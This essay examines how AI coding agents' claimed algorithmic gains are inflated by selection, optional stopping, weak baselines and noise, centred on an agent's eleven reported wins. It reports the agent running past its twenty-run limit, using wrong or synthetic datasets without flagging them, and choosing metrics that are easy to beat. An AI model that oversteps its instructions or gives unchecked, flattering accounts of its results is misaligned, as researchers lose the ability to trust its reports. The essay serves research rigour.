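# Winner's curse and selective reporting in the algorithmic gains that AI agents claim

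## What the agent reported and how a gain is measured

An AI coding agent is a large language model with tools that let it write a program, run it, read the output and revise the code repeatedly with little human help. Researchers use such agents to improve existing algorithms. The agent receives a published method, tries variations on it and reports the one that scored best. That score can overstate what the new method achieves, because a result picked for coming out on top usually owes part of its position to luck. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. Selective reporting, which means publishing favourable results without the other trials, hides how many trials the result was picked from. A gain can also look too large because the older method ran with poor settings, or because the write-up does not match what the program did.

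For the short paper *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (April 2026), Worasait Suwannik asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve eleven published algorithms from eleven fields. The agent reported that it had beaten the existing method every time, always within a single working day. Suwannik writes in the abstract that Claude Code "reported" improvements, but in the conclusion that the pipeline "achieved" them. The evidence supports "reported", because Suwannik accepted the agent's figures without running the code independently.

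### From a prompt to eleven results

Suwannik used Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and compiles a report with citations, to find algorithms worth improving. The request named a field and asked for a paper published after 2021 in a journal in the upper half of the rankings, with public datasets and Python or C++ code on GitHub. The code had to finish on at least two datasets within 30 seconds. This time limit made twenty successive trials practical; Suwannik relaxed it for the machine learning experiment, where training takes longer. The date condition was meant to reduce the chance that the model had already seen improvements to the same work in its training data. One of the eleven papers, on combinatorial optimisation, came from a student seminar instead. These conditions favour small, fast, self-contained programs, so the eleven cases are not a representative sample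 of computational science.

Suwannik then placed each paper in Claude Code's working folder and gave the agent a one-paragraph prompt. In its final form it asked the agent to do the following:

1. Read the paper and choose a metric and a dataset that allow quick experiments and offer "clear potential for improvement".
2. Reproduce the paper's baseline on that choice, using the original code or data where available. The baseline is the existing method, or its score, with which the new method has to compete.
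3. Write a more effective implementation and refine it for up to twenty runs. A run is one version of the code, executed and scored.
4. Save the code, the results and a planning document for every run, with the hypothesis, the changes since the previous run and a comparison with the baseline.
5. Stop as soon as a result surpasses the performance reported in the paper, and summarise the findings.

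The first instruction lets the agent choose where to compare its method with the published one. A paper may report five measures on ten datasets, and the agent looks for the combination where the published method seems easiest to beat. That is a sensible way to find a weakness, but success there is little evidence of a gain on the other forty-nine combinations. The stopping rule ends the search at the first favourable score, whether it came from a better algorithm or a lucky run. It also sets the published figure as the target, although step 2 has just produced a second figure for the same method on the agent's own machine, and the two may differ.

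The protocol varied across the eleven experiments. Suwannik refined the prompt, adding the results file and the summary after early experiments and later restricting the agent to Python and C++. Sessions began with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Suwannik switched to Claude Opus 4.6 several times after reaching a usage limit.

The results, as Suwannik lists them, are these:

| Field | Measure | Reported result | Source of the gain |
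|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial optimisation | Runtime | 193× faster, consistently near-optimal | New algorithm |
| Explainable AI | Sparsity | Lower sparsity | New algorithm |
| Pattern mining | Runtime | 6.4× faster | Data representation |
| Image segmentation | Quality at high K | Global optimum; over 1,000× faster | New algorithm |
| Data streaming | F1 (a score for accuracy of detection) at 10 KB | Higher F1 | Compact representation |
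| Distributed systems | Lookup latency | Over 2× faster | Data structure |
| Network security | Defence success rate | More than doubled | New algorithm |
| Graph learning | Accuracy | 8% | Replacement of the algorithm |
| Molecular simulation | Kinetic temperature error | Lower at all tested values | Better momentum estimator |
| Computational physics | Runtime | Reduced | Code optimisation |
| Bioinformatics | Runtime | 10.5× faster (typical), 34.3× (large) | Algorithmic redesign |

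Four of the eleven entries give the direction of the change but not its size. The 8% reported for graph learning could mean eight percentage points or a relative increase of 8%. No entry has an error bar.

Some of the gains have an explanation that a reader could check without trusting any score. In one experiment, the agent noticed that the quantity to optimise splits into separate segments. Dynamic programming, a standard technique that solves such problems piece by piece, therefore finds the exact optimum, whereas the published method searches by approximation. In the computational physics case, the original code solved a harder problem than it needed to, and the agent's version avoids the computationally intensive intermediate step. These explanations make a real improvement plausible, but they do not establish its size.

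### How many runs lie behind each result

The eleven experiments covered eleven algorithms, each with its own baseline, and each experiment contained a series of runs. Suwannik gives the number of runs for only one experiment, on graph learning. The agent had not beaten the baseline there after twenty runs. It titled its twentieth planning document "Final Comprehensive Approach" but kept going until run 38, where Suwannik counts the experiment as a success. If the agent had kept to the limit in the prompt, ten of the eleven experiments would have counted as successes.

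The missing run counts matter because of the stopping rule. If the agent stops as soon as it beats the baseline, the number of runs is the number of tries it needed. A gain found on the nineteenth try, after eighteen failures, is much more likely to be a fluke than one found on the first.

*Rehearse* (2026) analyzes the records of AutoSOTA, a system in which agents propose and test modifications to a method. In the first two iterations, 70% of the modifications improved the score. From the sixth iteration on, 43% did, and the average improvement among the successful ones had shrunk from 3.6% to 0.3%. Small differences like these late improvements are the ones that chance most easily produces. Anyone with Suwannik's run-by-run files could check whether the eleven gains were early and large or late and marginal.

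Those files should exist, since the prompt required them, and Suwannik describes them as an auditable log. But the paper doesn't link to them, and searches for the author's name and the file names found no public copy. Experiments on coding agents often lack complete public records. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) covers 146 peer-reviewed papers on coding agents, which contained at least 226 experiments. Of these, 31 experiments, fewer than one in seven, shared traces (stored records of what the agent did) for every attempt at a task.

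Even a complete set of files might leave gaps. Suwannik took the idea of documenting each run from a mathematical case that the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2026) described in *Claude's Cycles*. Knuth had been trying to split the connections of a family of networks into three routes, each of which visits every point once and returns to its start. His friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 and told it to update a plan file after every program. The agent found a construction for all odd sizes at its 31st exploration, after about an hour. But some earlier results were lost in restarts, and Stappers had to remind the agent repeatedly to keep its records.

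Stappers tested the construction on every odd size from 3 to 101, Knuth proved that it always works, and Kim Morrison then verified the proof by computer. A proved construction is equally good whether it came on the first attempt or the thirty-first, so stopping at the first success did no harm. But Suwannik applied the same approach to measured scores, where a first success may be due to chance.

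### What Suwannik did not check

Suwannik calls the results preliminary and acknowledges that nobody audited the agent's code line by line or ran it outside the agent's own session. The same agent wrote the programs, ran them, documented the outcomes and helped draft the manuscript, so human review was the only independent step between the runs and the published table.

That review caught several mistakes. The agent sometimes used the wrong dataset files, and it used a synthetic dataset, without flagging that anything needed checking. Suwannik does not say which experiments were affected. In some experiments the agent began on a small dataset that Suwannik judged too unreliable as a benchmark, and it was told to switch to another. Such interventions probably made the comparisons fairer, but they also mean that a human who could see the early results helped choose the benchmark, and that errors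 were caught only if someone happened to look.

Each comparison covers one metric on one dataset, and in some experiments a gain on the chosen metric came with a loss on another. In pattern mining, the agent's gain is over a classical method rather than the one the original paper proposed, because the classical method did better on the selected dataset. The code on GitHub also gave different pattern counts from those in the original paper, so it may not be the version evaluated there. In network security, the original simulation engine is proprietary, so the agent built a simplified substitute and tested on 50 networks instead of the original 200. The reported doubling therefore compares scores from two different simulators. For computational physics, Suwannik's paper relies on what it calls an "unverified AI-generated report", in which one standard test case became slightly slower.

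Suwannik did not search the literature for the same improvements, so they may not be new, but this doesn't affect whether the new code performs better.

### Noise, seeds and held-out tests

A higher score need not mean a better method. Suppose a published program sorts documents into categories and gets 80.0% of them right, a figure we call the baseline. The program makes random choices as it learns, such as the order in which it goes through its training documents, and a number called the seed determines those choices. Someone runs the unchanged program with five different seeds and gets 79.1, 80.4, 80.0, 81.2 and 79.3. The average is 80.0, and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is about 0.85. This variation is called noise because it comes from the random choices and not from a change in the method.

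Next, an agent edits the program without changing its quality, and the new version happens to score 81.2. Under the rule in Suwannik's prompt, the agent has surpassed the published performance by 1.2 points and should stop. About half of the runs of a program exactly as good as the baseline would pass that test.

Something close to this happened in Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent modifies the training of a small language model and keeps the changes that lower its error. In a Hacker News thread that simonpure started, a commenter noticed that the last "kept improvement" in the project's plot was a change of the random seed from 42 to 137. This is a clear example of a gain without a change of method, though an anonymous comment about one plot is weak evidence of a general pattern.

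The size of the noise has to be measured, and researchers often don't measure it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that had been comparing ways of training a language model as if repeating one of them would give the same score. When they repeated one and changed only the seed, the scores changed. The error bar usually quoted for their 1,000-question benchmark was ±3.4 percentage points, which covers chance in the selection of questions. The variation from training was roughly twice as large. Runtimes also vary, even for a program with no random choices, because other processes compete for the same machine.

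A whole search by an agent can be as unpredictable as a single training run. In one set of trials, *Rehearse* ran an ordinary agent loop on a forecasting problem five times with different seeds. After 100 runs, the reduction in error ranged from 31.1% to 59.9%, so anyone who saw only one search would have judged the agent's ability very differently depending on the seed.

Some builders of research agents now include a noise measurement in the loop. In *AutoScientists* (2026), the system estimates how much the score of unchanged code varies from run to run. It accepts an improvement of more than two standard deviations directly, and anything smaller has to beat the current best again with a second seed. In the document example the threshold would be 1.7 points, so the gain of 1.2 would need a repeat. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) is stricter, and its framework always reruns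 an agent's best result on new seeds before crediting it. Giving both methods the same seed also reduces the noise and takes less compute. Prime Intellect, an AI company, observed several models doing this in a benchmark on training small language models quickly, where seed noise makes improvements hard to recognise. Suwannik's paper reports neither repeated seeds nor a measured spread for any of the eleven experiments.

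New seeds do not remove every source of luck. If the agent in the example sees its score on the same 1,000 documents after each run, it will keep edits that suit those particular documents, and the advantage will persist under any seed. A held-out test, which uses documents that played no part in developing or choosing the method, is needed to expose this advantage. Suwannik describes no such test. The omission matters most for measures such as accuracy and less when a program returns the same output but runs faster, though even then the speed-up can depend on the shape of one dataset.

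### Four parts of a claimed gain

These problems, together with the choice of baseline, fit into one sum:

claimed gain = true gain + inflation from selection + baseline shortfall + errors in comparison or reporting

The invented example illustrates each part. In its write-up, the agent reports an accuracy of 85.0% against the published 80.0%, a claimed gain of 5.0 points. The best run in the log scored 84.5%. The same version averages 83.5% over many fresh seeds and on held-out documents. The old program averages 82.0% once someone spends as much effort adjusting its settings as the agent spent on the new one.

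| Part | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True gain | Average score of the new method minus average score of the well-tuned baseline | 83.5 − 82.0 = 1.5 |
| Inflation from selection | Score of the chosen run minus average score of the same version | 84.5 − 83.5 = 1.0 |
| Baseline shortfall | Average score of the well-tuned baseline minus the baseline score used | 82.0 − 80.0 = 2.0 |
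| Errors in comparison or reporting | Claimed gain minus the difference that a correct comparison of the same runs would give | 5.0 − 4.5 = 0.5 |

The parts must add up to 5.0 because the intermediate scores cancel. The sum doesn't explain or predict anything, but it assigns every point of a claimed gain to a part, and each part needs different evidence. Reruns and held-out data measure the inflation from selection. Measuring the shortfall requires tuning the baseline, and errors in the write-up show up only in the code and logs.

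Any part of a positive claimed gain can be negative. The people who published the baseline may have reported their own best run, which would make 80.0 too high and the agent's target unfairly hard. If the true gain is negative, the new method is worse than the baseline, and the other parts outweigh the loss. How the gain is divided into parts also depends on convention, especially on how much tuning counts as fair. The sum covers only one metric on one dataset, so a method with a true gain of 1.5 points could still do worse on everything else the original paper measured.

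Speed-ups are ratios, so their parts multiply instead of adding. If the original program in the pattern mining case could have run twice as fast with better settings, the claimed factor of 6.4 would consist of a factor of 2 from the weak baseline and a factor of 3.2 from everything else. In base-ten logarithms, this becomes 0.81 = 0.30 + 0.51, so the four parts add up as before. Logarithms also prevent a mistake with averages. If a method is ten times faster on one dataset and ten times slower on another, averaging the ratios gives a speed-up of about five, while averaging their logarithms gives a speed-up of exactly one, which is no gain. The size of a claim can suggest where to look for problems. Ordinary timing fluctuations of a few per cent cannot produce a 193-fold speed-up, but a very slow baseline can, and so can a new program that skips part of the work.

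## Picking the best of many noisy results

In the invented example, selection accounted for 1.0 of the 5.0 points. In a real search, the amount due to selection depends on the noise, how many versions the agent tried and how much those versions truly differ. The reasoning that connects these quantities began in the oil industry.

### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

Arco, an American oil company, once won every tract it bid on at a drilling lease sale, and the purchases strained its budget for a couple of years. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, three employees, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, were responsible for preventing a repeat. Their 1971 paper *Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations* coined the term "winner's curse".

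Nobody knows before drilling how much oil lies under a tract, so each company bases its bid on an estimate. Suppose a tract is worth $10 million and five companies estimate its value at $7, $9, $10, $11 and $13 million. The average estimate is correct, but if each company bids its own estimate, the highest bidder wins the tract and loses $3 million. This can happen even if no company is habitually optimistic, because the winner is the company that overestimated the most. A later mathematical treatment, *On Competitive Bidding*, supported the argument and showed that it holds much more generally. The economist Richard Thaler (1988) suggested demonstrating the effect by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will probably fall well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid will exceed it.

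*Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* recounts a debate among economists over whether oil companies overbid because of the winner's curse. A bidder who understands the effect can bid less than their estimate, but the highest estimate is still too high on average.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, applied the same reasoning to a single organisation whose analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. An agent's search has the same structure, with versions of a program as the options and their scores as the estimates.

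A simple example shows where the bias comes from. Suppose two versions of a program are both exactly as good as the baseline, and each run is equally likely to score one point above the baseline or one point below it. Each score is unbiased, since its average difference from the baseline is zero. Of the four equally likely outcomes for the pair, the better score is −1 only when both runs score low, and +1 in the other three, so it averages +0.5. Choosing the higher score therefore overstates the program's gain by half a point on average.

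### Twenty worthless variants

Noise in real scores often follows a bell curve, the normal distribution, at least roughly. For n independent draws from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected value of the highest draw is

κ(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The integral adds up all the ways one of the n draws can land at x while the other n − 1 stay below it. The expected inflation in points is κ(n) times the standard deviation of the noise.

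| Variants tried (n) | Expected highest draw, κ(n) | Best apparent gain if all variants are worthless and the noise is 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

If the baseline's score is exact, an agent that tries twenty variants, all truly equal to the baseline, should therefore expect the best one to show a gain of about 0.93 points. Most of this inflation comes from the first few tries. With four variants, the expected gain is already 1.03 standard deviations of the noise, more than half the value for twenty, and going from twenty to a hundred adds only about a third. Noise matters more than the number of variants, since doubling the noise doubles the inflation.

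The number of tries also matters for acceptance thresholds, such as the two standard deviations in AutoScientists. A worthless variant passes that threshold about once in 44 tries, so the probability that at least one passes in twenty tries is 37%.

### When some variants really are better

Agents do find improvements, so the assumption that every variant is worthless is too harsh. Let the true effects of the variants average zero, with some helping and some hurting, and let their standard deviation be s. Each score x is then the sum of a true effect t and a noise term e with standard deviation σ:

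x = t + e

The task is to estimate t from x. Try an estimate of the form b·x, where b is a fixed number. The best b leaves an error, t − b·x, that has no remaining correlation with the score, because any correlation could be used to improve the estimate. This condition gives

Cov(t, x) − b · Var(x) = 0

The true effect and the noise are independent, so Cov(t, x) is s² and Var(x) is s² + σ². Therefore

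b = s² / (s² + σ²)

This number, called the shrinkage factor, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If both parts follow normal distributions, the formula holds for the highest of many scores as well as for any other, because the leftover error is then independent of all the scores used to pick the winner.

If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the factor is 0.09 / 0.34, or about 0.26. The scores have a standard deviation of √0.34, or 0.58, so the best of twenty appears to gain 1.87 × 0.58 = 1.09 points on average. Of this, 0.26 × 1.09 = 0.29 points are real on average, and the other 0.80 are luck.

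The search was still worth doing. Picking a variant at random would have gained nothing on average, while picking by true effect would have gained about 0.56. Picking by noisy scores gained half of that, even though the reported gain was nearly four times too high.

Real differences can also be much larger than the noise, and then the problem fades:

| Spread of true effects (noise 0.5, twenty variants) | Shrinkage factor | Apparent gain of the best | Real part | Inflation |
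|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 2.09 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| 2.0 | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.62 | 0.23 |

Smith and Winkler illustrated this with a simulation of three options, but an error made the curse look weaker than it is. In their correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) give an expected disappointment of 0.85 for three equally good options with noise of 1. When the true values are one unit apart, it is 0.54, not 0.22 as in the original paper. It falls to 0.07 only when they are three units apart, and the highest estimate then belongs to the best option 98% of the time.

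The average true effect may not be zero. If most changes do harm, scores should shrink towards a negative average. If the average effect is −0.3 in the example with a spread of 0.3, the best of twenty shows a gain of 0.79 points. The agent would report this as a clear improvement, although the expected true effect is −0.01.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found that harmful changes can be the norm. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small test. The first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the version they were meant to replace.

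Hu and Tang also scored the rewrites on 600 held-out questions, so they could check the shrinkage formula. When the winner was chosen using 16 questions, its real advantage over the other rewrites in its round was between 1% and 51% of the measured advantage. Multiplying the measured advantages by an estimated shrinkage factor brought their average to within 0.6 points of the held-out average, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage. The factor estimated from any single search was imprecise, though.

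Shrinkage can also change which variant ranks first. Suppose one variant gains 0.8 points in a careful test with noise of 0.2, and another gains 1.0 in a quick test with noise of 0.5. With the same spread of true effects as before, the first gain shrinks to about 0.55 and the second to 0.26. An agent that ranks by raw score would wrongly keep the second variant. A commenter on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* makes the same point with boxes of coins whose labels vary in accuracy.

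### Related variants and shared tests

The calculations so far treat the errors in the scores as independent. But an agent's variants are usually edits of one program, and they tend to get the same things right and wrong. An error that all variants share doesn't affect which one scores highest. In Hu and Tang's experiments, roughly half of the error variance in the measured gains was shared across variants. If the same were true of the twenty worthless variants, the noise that differs between them would fall from 0.5 to 0.35 points, and the best apparent gain would fall from 0.93 to 0.66.

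The shared error doesn't disappear. If the baseline had an unlucky run and scored half a point too low, all twenty variants appear to gain an extra half point over it. Such errors cancel out across many searches, but within one search, only repeating the baseline can reveal them, however many more variants are tested. The problem is worse when the variants are similar in true quality, because luck then has more influence on which one scores highest.

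Using the same test questions for every variant is mostly an advantage. An easy set of questions raises all the scores together, so the comparison depends only on the questions where two variants disagree. The problem is reusing the questions, round after round, to decide which variants to keep. In a preregistered study by Hu and Tang, complete searches with 16 reused questions ended with a score 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

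The current version's lucky, inflated score may also protect the search from further mistakes, because it raises the score a new version needs to be accepted. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in", and their results fit it, although they did not isolate it. They also tried more cautious rules for accepting changes, but over whole searches none produced better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher. In these experiments, the winner's curse did more harm to the reported figures than to the search.

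Public rankings of language models show how much the inflation can shrink when candidates differ in quality and their results are correlated. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks on which 173 systems had been scored by February 2026. Two systems shared the lead at 79.2%. Such a score has a standard error of about 1.8 points because the benchmark contains only a sample of possible tasks. If all 173 systems were equally good and succeeded on unrelated tasks, the best score would be almost 5 points too high. Xu and colleagues estimate that it is 0.9 points too high, because most of the systems are too far behind for luck to lift them to the top, and those near the top tend to solve the same tasks.

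Even 0.9 points is large here, because seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record in 2025 were smaller than that. The seven new leaders may well have been better than their predecessors, but leads this small are not enough to show it. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two benchmarks with the largest estimates had only 50 tasks each. Halving the inflation requires about four times as many tasks.

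### Why the reader needs the number of trials

Suppose two reports each give a gain of 0.93 points, with noise of 0.5. In the first, a researcher chose one variant in advance and tested it once. A worthless variant would score at least that high about 3% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence of an improvement. In the second, the variant was the best of twenty. The best of twenty worthless variants would score at least that high 47% of the time, so the same gain is almost no evidence of an improvement.

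The shrinkage factor does not contain n, so a score of 1.09 shrinks to 0.29 whether it was the best of two variants or of two hundred. That is correct if the spread of true effects is known, but readers hardly ever know it, and commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* complained that it isn't obvious what to assume. In an agent's search, readers can estimate the spread if they also have the losing runs. If the twenty scores have a standard deviation of 0.58, and repeated runs of one unchanged version have a standard deviation of 0.5, the true effects must have a spread of about √(0.34 − 0.25) = 0.3. This estimate is rough with only twenty scores, but readers can't make one at all if the write-up reports only the winner.

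Picking the best version is a legitimate way to search, and it becomes selective reporting only when the write-up leaves out the other trials. Besides the numbered runs, those trials include abandoned sessions, datasets that the agent dropped after a poor result, and measures that it tried and replaced. Each was another chance to get a good result by luck. Stopping at the first success, as Suwannik's prompt required, also changes how to calculate the effect of luck.

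Human researchers have long left out trials of this kind. D. Sculley and colleagues argued in a 2018 position paper, *Winner's Curse?*, that rigour in machine learning experiments had perhaps not kept pace with reported progress. The problem extends to research that uses data to choose prices or treatments. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveys papers that judge a chosen policy with a model estimated from data, which tends to favour policies whose benefits the model overestimates. Most of the papers don't justify judging policies this way, and few use a method that would reduce the curse.

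### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best-known dispute about hidden trials concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. Visitors enter a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private variants there before choosing which one to release. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

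Singh and colleagues argued that this amounts to taking the best of n. They simulated variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score as the number of variants grew. Their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. They also tested real models, submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

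The leaderboard's operators first replied that they only publish the score of the model a company actually releases. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that this misses the paper's point. A company that has seen all the private scores can release the variant that did best, and the published score is then partly due to luck.

The operators made better arguments in a longer answer, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They argued that the simulated gain depends entirely on how widely the variants' scores spread, and that Singh and colleagues had picked that spread arbitrarily. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with noise. If a company finds a better variant by testing several, the leaderboard is working as intended. In the operators' own simulation, the best of 50 identical variants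 scored about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. This excess shrinks towards zero as new votes accumulate after a model's release.

The two sides' figures can be reconciled. The identical copies had uncertainty intervals of roughly ±20 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10, and a 17-point gap between two copies is unsurprising. With that standard error, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high. The operators' figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, which would require roughly four times as many votes. So luck adds perhaps 10 to 20 points under these conditions, and a gain of 50 or 100 would have to include real differences between the variants.

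LMArena's operators are right that fresh votes remove the inflation, because those votes are a held-out test. But news coverage of a launch is based on the early score. LMArena announced that, for companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A figure in a published paper gets no similar correction unless someone reruns the experiment.

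### Why the ImageNet rankings survived

For almost a decade, researchers developed image recognition models on the same two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and often adjusted settings directly on the test images. If reusing a test were always as harmful as in Hu and Tang's smallest experiments, we would expect much of the progress in those years to be an illusion. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked the results by building new test sets with images from the original sources, repeating the original labelling procedure as closely as they could.

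Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test. Later models lost less accuracy, which is the opposite of what heavy overfitting should produce. If models had adapted to the particular images in the old tests, later models should have lost the most, because their developers had had more opportunities to learn from those tests. The order of the models barely changed, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

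Recht and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to harder images. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how many human annotators had to agree that a picture showed the labeled object. On the version with the most agreement, models scored 2 points higher than on the original test. On the version that matched the original most closely, they scored 12 points lower. The experiment cannot rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount, but such overfitting would not change one model's gain over another, which is the quantity that matters here.

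The old ImageNet test could order models across the wide range of accuracies that Recht and colleagues list, from 35% to 83%, but not at the top, where scores differed by a few tenths of a point. The fourth-best model on the old test came first on the new one, and the former leader fell to third.

The size of the test explains much of this. The original ImageNet test had 50,000 images, so a score near 76% has a standard error of only 0.2 points from the random choice of images. Even the luckiest of a thousand equally good models would score 0.6 points too high. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, calculate that such a test can score more than 250,000 models with 95% confidence that every score is within one point of the true value, as long as the models' developers have not used the test's results.

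Developers had used the results, however, and in theory this can be far more damaging. Someone who combines k earlier models according to their scores on n test images can create an error as large as √(k/n), which is about 14 percentage points for a thousand models and 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues suggest that nothing like this happened partly because the models were so similar that thousands of them gave far fewer separate chances of a lucky score. The researchers compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas independent errors would have produced 62%.

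Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had proposed another reason in 2015, which is that researchers mostly react when a method clearly beats the current record and ignore small differences below it. This limits how much they can learn about the particular test images. Blum and Hardt applied the same restriction in the Ladder, a procedure for running competitions that announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a large enough margin. A study of more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, also found little evidence of severe overfitting.

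*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when a benchmark scores models on several criteria at once. With one overall score, only a new record reveals anything about the hidden test. Adding criteria means that far more submissions are the best under some weighting, and each of those can reveal something too. The paper proves that the number of test items needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit.

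Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. Their program submitted thousands of random combinations of two existing models and used the feedback to build a final combination. In 95% of trials, this final combination ranked first on the reused test but not on held-out data when the benchmark revealed the results of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. The share was 49% when the benchmark revealed only new records in the overall score. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same weakness.

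Suwannik's agent also had several criteria to choose from, though its searches were far shorter than these attacks. The ImageNet results still don't support its gains, because they come from a test with 50,000 items and a fixed measure that every developer had to use.

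## What eleven successes out of eleven show

Luck can inflate one gain, but eleven gains out of eleven seem much harder to get by luck. One possible first check is the sign test, which counts wins and ignores the size of each gain. If every new program were exactly as good as its baseline, each comparison would be a coin toss, and the probability of eleven wins would be (1/2)¹¹, or 1 in 2,048.

That figure depends on four assumptions: the agent gets one comparison per experiment, a worthless program wins half the time, nobody picks targets for being easy to beat, and a mistake in one experiment doesn't recur in the others. Suwannik's study gives reasons to doubt all four, though some matter more than others.

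### Twenty chances to win once

Optional stopping means trying until a result is favourable and then stopping. Suwannik's prompt required it, with a limit of twenty runs per experiment. Suppose a worthless variant beats the published score with probability p in any one run, and the runs are independent. The agent fails only if all twenty runs fail, so an experiment succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

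If eleven independent experiments each have the same probability of success, the probability that all of them succeed is that probability raised to the eleventh power. In the table, a noise unit is one standard deviation of the noise, which follows a bell curve.

| Chance that a worthless variant wins one run (p) | Target's height above the variant's true average, in noise units | One experiment succeeds within 20 runs | All eleven succeed | Average apparent gain at the first success, in noise units |
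|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.84 | 98.8% | 88% | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 1.28 | 87.8% | 24% | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 64.2% | 0.8% | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 18.2% | about 1 in 140 million | 0.34 |

Eleven successes would still be surprising at p = 0.05, while at p = 0.20 a single failure would be surprising. The agent also ignored the limit once, continuing to a 38th run on graph learning. If every experiment could have gone on that long, the chance of eleven successes at p = 0.05 would rise from 0.8% to 18%. With no limit, the agent would eventually succeed at any p above zero.

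p depends mainly on how far the target lies above the variant's true average, compared with the noise. If the original paper published an average score, a variant of equal quality beats it half the time. If the paper published a lucky score, p is lower, and lower still for variants that make the algorithm worse. If the published runtime was measured on an older computer, p can be close to 1. If a program always returns the same output, a worthless variant cannot win on accuracy by luck.

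In practice, p can be substantial. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) found that almost every serious candidate from its agents scored within noise of the baseline. When scores are that close, a worthless variant can easily win.

Rerunning an unchanged system shows how often a rule counts gains that aren't there. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains* for a rule that counts a maths problem as newly solved if a language model failed it 128 times before training and got it right at least once in 128 tries afterwards. They evaluated an untrained model twice, and the rule counted 7 of 25 problems as newly solved. Requiring two correct answers reduced the count to zero, but over 110 such comparisons the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of the problems. A single measurement of the false success rate can therefore mislead.

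Stopping rules can also mislead when there is only one variant to test. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) reports 2,000 comparisons of game-playing agents in which there was no true difference. A monitor checked each comparison after every hand from the thirtieth onwards and stopped as soon as a standard 95% interval excluded zero. This procedure falsely detected a difference in 61% of comparisons, whereas a single check at a time fixed in advance should do so in about 5%.

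Some tests remain valid however often someone checks the results. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) used one that works like a bet. For each question that only one of the two versions answers correctly, the bettor stakes half of the current money on the new version. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. If the new version is no better, the bet is at best fair, and the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting amount. The agent adopts the new version only if the money reaches that level, which takes at least eight wins.

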